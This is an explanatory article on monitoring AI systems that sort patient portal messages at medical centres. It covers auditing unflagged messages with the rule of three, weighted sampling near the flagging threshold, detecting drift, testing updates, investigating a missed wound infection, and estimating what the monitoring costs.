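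Research on patients' preferences has looked at replies rather than sorting, but it gives some guidance. In 40 interviews, almost all patients wanted a clinician to review AI-drafted messages, and most wanted to know when AI was involved, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. Ochsner already adds a footer to such replies. In a survey of 1,185 patients, 57.4% preferred a faster AI answer to logistical questions, but 63.1% would rather wait for a professional to answer medical ones, according to TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* Patients seem likely to accept software that gets their refill request to the right person sooner, as long as a clinician still reads what they write about their symptoms.

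## Monitoring the sorter after launch

A nurse who opens a message flagged by mistake sees that it could have waited. An urgent message that the sorter misses sits in the ordinary queue with thousands of others, and the nurse who eventually opens it may deal with it without thinking about the missing flag. Staff therefore complain more about false alarms than about misses. A centre that responds only to complaints will keep raising the threshold for flagging, and the sorter will miss more urgent messages. The Southern California developers quoted by TechTarget deliberately accepted extra false alarms on serious symptoms, and a dashboard that tracked only precision would make that choice look like a fault. Centres have to look for misses too, mostly among unflagged messages.

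### Auditing unflagged messages

The most direct check for missed urgent messages is for clinicians to read a random sample of unflagged messages and count the urgent ones. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 messages a day, the sorter leaves 9,800 unflagged, and clinicians read 300 of these without finding anything urgent. If a share *p* of unflagged messages is urgent, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The centre can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/300, or 1%, so the sorter could still be missing up to about 98 urgent messages a day.

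Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30. The table applies the rule to a sorter that catches 107 urgent messages a day, the earlier estimate for UCLA's sorter.

| Unflagged messages read, none urgent | Highest plausible rate | Missed per day at that rate | Sensitivity at that rate | Reading time at one minute each |
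|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 98 | 52% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 78% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 92% | 50 hours |

By the same estimate, UCLA's sorter would miss about 35 urgent messages on such a day, and an audit of 300 messages would still find none of them about a third of the time.

Requiring a sample with no misses causes the opposite problem, because it can fail a sorter that is within the limit. A sorter with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, would get through 3,000 messages without a miss only 22% of the time. The committee can allow for a miss by setting a larger sample in advance. Finding one urgent message in an audit of about 4,750 supports the same 0.1% limit.

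Even a small audit can expose a very poor sorter. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, the study of Medicaid patients' messages, Claude Opus 4.7 left 1,714 messages unflagged, and 116 of them (6.8%) described hazards. A random sample of 50 of those unflagged messages would include at least one describing a hazard about 97% of the time. A centre could read 50 unflagged messages on the first day after launch and build up to 3,000 over the month.

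These calculations assume that auditors recognise every urgent message. If they overlook one in five, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a limit no lower than 0.125%. Mixing in some messages the sorter flagged as urgent, with all labels hidden, shows how many the auditors overlook. Some messages will be impossible to judge from the record. Auditors could report these separately, as *A prebill control plane for record integrity* suggests for indeterminate AI-written statements in clinical documentation. Reading messages on the day they arrive also lets auditors call any patient whose urgent message they find.

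#### Reading more messages near the threshold

Messages that score just below the threshold are more likely to be urgent than those with very low scores, so reading more of them helps reviewers find missed urgent messages sooner. The figures below are invented and cover a 30-day month at the same centre.

| | Just below the threshold | Far below it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unflagged messages | 24,000 | 270,000 |
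| Messages clinicians read | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Urgent messages they found | 25 | 3 |
| Messages represented by each one read | 24 | 135 |
| Estimated urgent messages | 600 | 405 |

Clinicians found 28 misses in the month's sample of 3,000 messages. They would have found about ten in a simple random sample of the same size. Weighting gives an estimate of 1,005 missed messages in the month, or about 34 a day. Without weighting, the centre would apply the sample's miss rate to the whole inbox and conclude that the sorter missed 91 a day.

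The centre should read messages from well below the threshold as well as those near it, because 40% of the misses in this example had such low scores. These misses are also the hardest to count. Finding three in a sample of 2,000 messages is compatible with about 3 to 39 missed messages a day in that part of the inbox, so the centre should combine several months' results before deciding that a small change there is real.

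If a language model returns only a label, the centre cannot use scores to find messages near a threshold. It can instead read a larger share of the messages that get different labels when the model runs twice, or that a second model flags. It still has to sample the rest and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

### Other signs of missed messages

Some misses show up in data that the centre already collects.

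| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that move a message up | Unflagged messages that a nurse recognised as urgent | Messages that nobody recognised, or that a nurse answered without correcting the label |
| Messages forwarded more than once | Messages that the sorter sent to the wrong person | Messages that the wrong person closed |
| Complaints and repeat messages | Delays and poor answers that patients noticed | Patients who gave up, went elsewhere or never knew |
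| Waiting times by label | Flagged messages that nobody opened, or a growing ordinary queue | Missed urgent messages, whose waits count as ordinary |

An override is most informative if the log also shows how long the message had waited. A nurse who moves a message up after ten minutes has corrected the sorter in time, but one who does so after two days has found a serious delay.

Staff can also lose track of a message after the sorter has flagged it. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* recommends giving every alert a status, such as acknowledged, escalated or resolved, and counting the alerts with no documented closure. For portal messages, that count would include flagged messages that a nurse opened and then left for someone else.

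Incident reports are a weak source of evidence about a sorter's errors. *Real-Time Access to Electronic Health Record via a Patient Portal* describes a Dutch university hospital where 190,000 patients had access to the portal over two years. Staff filed 63 incident reports under "patient portal", but only six concerned the portal, and one of those involved an electronic consultation. The reports cannot show whether the portal caused few problems or staff failed to notice or report them. A centre that relied on such reports could go years without learning that its sorter missed dozens of messages a day.

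#### Hospital visits after an unflagged message

A centre can also list patients who went to an emergency department or were in hospital within two days of sending an unflagged message. This requires a link between messages and visit records, which *Unseen Insights* lacked.

Many of the visits will be unrelated to the message. Adults on Medicaid make about 0.95 emergency visits a year nationally, according to a figure cited in the Medicaid study. At that rate, about 0.5% of patients would make an emergency visit in any two-day period (0.95 × 2 / 365). About 51 visits would then follow the 9,800 unflagged messages by coincidence, more than the 35 messages that UCLA's sorter would miss. Patients who write to their doctors are probably sicker than average, which would raise the number of coincidental visits.

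The list is still a good place to look for misses, since 51 messages take less than an hour to read. Reviewers should read them mixed with messages that were not followed by a visit, without knowing which are which, because a vague remark about tiredness looks like an obvious warning once the reader knows that the patient had a heart attack. The list omits patients who stayed at home or went to another hospital.

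Medical centres should count unanswered messages separately, because an unanswered message is a problem whether or not the patient ends up in hospital. *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals*, a review, describes a study by Plate and colleagues of patients who sent more than two messages. When the clinic's response rate was below 75%, these patients had significantly more emergency visits and readmissions within 90 days. This does not prove that unanswered messages caused the visits and readmissions, because patients who are getting worse may write more often and ask harder questions.

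### Changing demand or failing software

A sorter's results can change even if nobody has modified it. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the model's input, such as a wave of questions about a new vaccine. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the input and the right answer. For example, after a manufacturer recalls a heart device, a message asking about it may be urgent even though the same words were routine the day before.

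Kaiser Permanente's programme in Northern California, which labels messages before regional staff handle them, shows how much ordinary demand can vary. Liu and colleagues measured how much each label varied from week to week between April and August 2023, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average).

| Label | Coefficient of variation | Messages in five months |
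|---|---:|---:|
| Influenza vaccine | 96.4 | 6,650 |
| Mpox | 43.1 | 859 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 35.2 | 46,219 |
| Neck and back pain | 4.7 | 145,577 |
| Medications | 4.5 | 1,546,411 |
| Controlled substances | 4.2 | 148,569 |

The figure for influenza vaccine probably reflects seasonal demand, since few patients ask about flu shots in May and many do once clinics announce them. The weekly number of mpox messages varied partly because it was small. At about 39 messages a week, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 16.

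Each label needs its own alert limits because some labels vary much more than others from week to week. If the centre sent an alert whenever a label's weekly share moved 20% from its average, the influenza vaccine label would probably trigger it most weeks. The medications label would trigger it only after moving more than four standard deviations, such as from 32.8% of messages to about 26%. Where demand is seasonal, the limits need to be based on a full year of data, and Liu and colleagues' five months included no winter.

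General-purpose drift measures can also miss the changes that matter most. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. This index compares the current share *a* of messages in each category with the earlier share *e*, and adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all categories. Suppose the sorter used to flag 3% of messages and now flags 1%. The index is

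(0.01 − 0.03) × ln(0.01/0.03) + (0.99 − 0.97) × ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.02

Two-thirds of the flags have disappeared, yet the index is less than a tenth of the alert level. For rare cases such as urgent messages, counting flags is simpler and more sensitive than using the index. If chance were the only source of variation, a sorter that normally raises 206 flags a day would raise fewer than 163 only about once in three years. Weekends and holidays add more variation, so the centre should compare each day's count with those from the same weekday in earlier weeks.

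#### Finding the cause

A change in flags or labels could mean that either the patients or the software changed. To find out which, the centre can rerun the sorter on a fixed set of labelled messages and have clinicians label a sample of new ones.

| Labels on the stored messages | Sensitivity on new messages | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Patients are writing about different things, and the sorter copes |
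| Unchanged | Lower | Patients describe problems the sorter handles badly, or clinicians now treat different messages as urgent |
| Changed | Any | Somebody changed the model, its instructions or its settings, or the model gives inconsistent answers |

Running 200 stored messages through the sorter costs less than $9 at the highest price that Gleason reports for the Johns Hopkins interface, so a centre could do it every day. It can also compare the sorter's labels with other records. If the sorter applies the medications label a fifth less often but patients order as many refills as before, the software is the more likely cause.

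Liu and colleagues' figures are not enough to answer this question for Northern California, because developers updated the labelling software "bimonthly" and the study did not report results by version. "Bimonthly" could mean every two months or twice a month, which would be two or three updates during the study or about ten. A sudden rise in one label could reflect an outbreak or a new version of the software. Liu and colleagues suggest using labels to spot emerging health trends, but this works only if somebody first rules out a software change.

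### Testing an update before it goes live

A sorter can change even if its model stays the same. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* recommends local review and version tracking for instructions, templates, thresholds and the software's place in the workflow, as well as for model versions. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* adds that threshold changes should be reversible and should not arrive unannounced in a software update. A centre that buys its sorter depends on the supplier to announce changes, so the contract should require it. Running stored messages through the sorter every day can catch changes that the supplier failed to mention.

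An update that improves overall accuracy can still be unsafe. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* compared models' classifications of 3,831 referrals before and after they received labelled examples. ChatGPT 5.1 corrected 556 of its earlier errors but got 454 referrals wrong that it had previously got right. These changes affected more than a quarter of the referrals but raised its accuracy by less than three percentage points. Even after receiving examples, the models did consistently badly on some rare categories, including acute loss of vision, one of the most urgent reasons to see an eye doctor.

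The centre should compare the old and new versions of the sorter message by message. Suppose each version catches 170 of 200 urgent test messages, but the new one misses six that the old one caught and catches six that the old one missed. Sensitivity is unchanged, yet all six newly missed messages could be about suicidal thoughts. A clinician should read every urgent message that the old version caught and the new one missed. Even if the new version catches all 170 messages that the old one caught, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the true share of such messages it would miss.

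After this test, the new version can run silently beside the old one for a week or two. If they differ on 100 messages a day, clinicians need to read only those 100 to see what the update would change. This check does not find urgent messages that both versions miss. The old version should stay ready to switch back on.

Developers may also want to retrain the sorter on the misses that audits find. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, supports reusing such cases if the retrained software passes an independent test. For a message sorter, this means reserving some audited misses only for testing.

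For each message, the log should record the software version, instructions, threshold, score, label and destination, as well as who opened the message, when, and any override. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a missed message came before or after an update.

### A schedule of checks

*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends choosing in advance two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, and making a standing group responsible for acting on them. A message sorter needs a few more such conditions, because some of its failures can harm patients within hours.

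| When | What the centre checks | Who reads the result | What triggers a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Every message has a label or is in the fallback pool | Manager on duty | Staff cannot find a missing message within an hour |
| Daily | Number of flags; labels on 200 stored messages | Analyst on call | Flags fall below the normal range, or stored urgent messages lose their flags, and nobody can explain why that day |
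| Daily | Unopened flagged messages; longest wait for an unflagged one | Nurse in charge | Unflagged messages pass the maximum wait and extra staff cannot catch up |
| Monthly | Weighted audit of unflagged messages; audit of messages that clerks closed | Physician responsible for the sorter's safety | The estimated number of misses or overlooked symptoms exceeds the committee's limit |
| Monthly | Hospital visits, overrides, repeated forwarding, complaints, and results by patient group | Oversight committee | Several similar misses that the centre cannot yet prevent |
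| Each update | Old and new versions on test messages, then side by side on live ones | Safety physician and technical lead | The new version loses an urgent message and the safety physician does not accept the reason; the old version stays in use |

Pausing a sorter that only reorders messages returns them to order of arrival, so the 107 urgent messages that a sorter like UCLA's catches each day lose their priority. A sorter that catches only half of the urgent messages may still be better than none, so a bad monthly audit should lead to a pause only if staff would find urgent messages sooner without the sorter. If the sorter routes messages, pausing it sends them all to clinicians, who are more likely than clerks to notice a symptom, so the committee can set a stricter limit. Lost messages justify pausing either kind of sorter.

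A pause can be limited to some types of message. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, depending on the risk. If clerks overlook symptoms mainly in requests for forms, the centre can send that category back to nurses and leave the others unchanged.

### Investigating a serious miss

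Suppose a patient writes at 2:30 on a Friday afternoon to ask for more dressings, and adds that her surgical wound has opened and smells. The sorter labels the message as a supply request. By the time a nurse opens it at 8:20 on Monday, the patient has a serious infection.

The clinic should first get the patient treated. On the same day, somebody should save the logs and look for other patients in the same position. This means searching recent unflagged messages for words such as "wound" and "dressing" and having a clinician read the results. The search may help more people than any other part of the investigation.

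The investigators then work out how much of the delay the sorter caused. If the logs show that a nurse reading in order of arrival would have reached the message at 4:05 on Friday, the sorter added about 64 hours. If nobody would have read it before Monday anyway, the main problem is that no one reads messages at weekends.

The centre then needs to find out why the flag was missing. A quick test is to run the message again without the request for dressings. If the flag then appears, the request made the sorter miss the symptom, and the centre should look for the same fault in other messages that combine a routine request with a symptom. If the flag still does not appear, the sorter may not recognise wound infections. The logs may instead show that the sorter never received the full text, or that it did flag the message but nobody opened it.

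Lowering the threshold until the sorter catches this one message is often unwise. For the hypothetical sorter used earlier to compare thresholds, going from 10% to 2% caught 20 more urgent messages but added 480 false alarms. The committee may still want that trade, but it should base the decision on all the labelled messages. A single miss also doesn't prove that the sorter has got worse, since a sorter with 75% sensitivity normally misses a quarter of urgent messages.

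The patient should hear what happened, including how the software contributed. The message, with her details removed, goes into the test set that every future version of the sorter has to pass. The investigation stays open until clinicians have checked that the fix works on new messages.

### What health systems publish, and what monitoring costs

The largest programmes publish very little about their monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the Southern California group continuously monitors its tool for drift and recalibrates it as needed. It does not report what the group measures, how often the group has recalibrated the tool or how many urgent messages the tool misses.

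In Kaiser Permanente's account of the Northern California programme, Gregg Gayre, the medical group's chief technology officer, says the group measures and reports its findings and calls this transparency crucial. The study he was referring to publishes label counts and weekly variation, which few others have done. But its main text gives no sensitivity figure, reports no audit of unflagged messages and does not describe how developers test each update. The group may do all of this internally, but other centres cannot learn from the results unless it publishes them.

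Research does not fill the gap. Of the 366 studies of portal messaging that Guo and colleagues reviewed, only 50 (13.7%) evaluated messaging systems or developed computational methods, and those included work on usability and the readability of messages. Monitoring is a problem for other medical AI too. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, and recommends naming an owner and setting "stop rules". In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, participants commonly described models whose performance drifted. There is a risk that nobody takes responsibility for monitoring sorters either, because the supplier can't read the centre's messages without permission and the centre may assume that the supplier is checking.

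No health system appears to have published what it spends on monitoring a sorter, but the main costs are easy to estimate for a centre with 10,000 messages a day. The estimates are based on one minute per message and $50 an hour, the rate the pairwise ranking team paid its clinicians.

| Check | Clinicians' time per year | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audit of 3,000 unflagged messages a month | 600 hours | $30,000 |
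| Review of 51 messages a day that a hospital visit followed | 310 hours | $15,500 |
| Daily run of 200 stored messages | None | $3,200 |
| Total | 910 hours | about $49,000 |

This comes to about 1.3 cents per message. This estimate leaves out second readers, analysts, investigations and audits of messages that clerks close, and experienced physicians cost more than $50 an hour, so the real figure could easily be several times higher. The Southern California group found no financial return from its tool, so a centre with a similar sorter should not count on savings to pay for the audits. It needs to budget for the audits before launch, because reading thousands of messages that are nearly all routine is an easy expense to cut.
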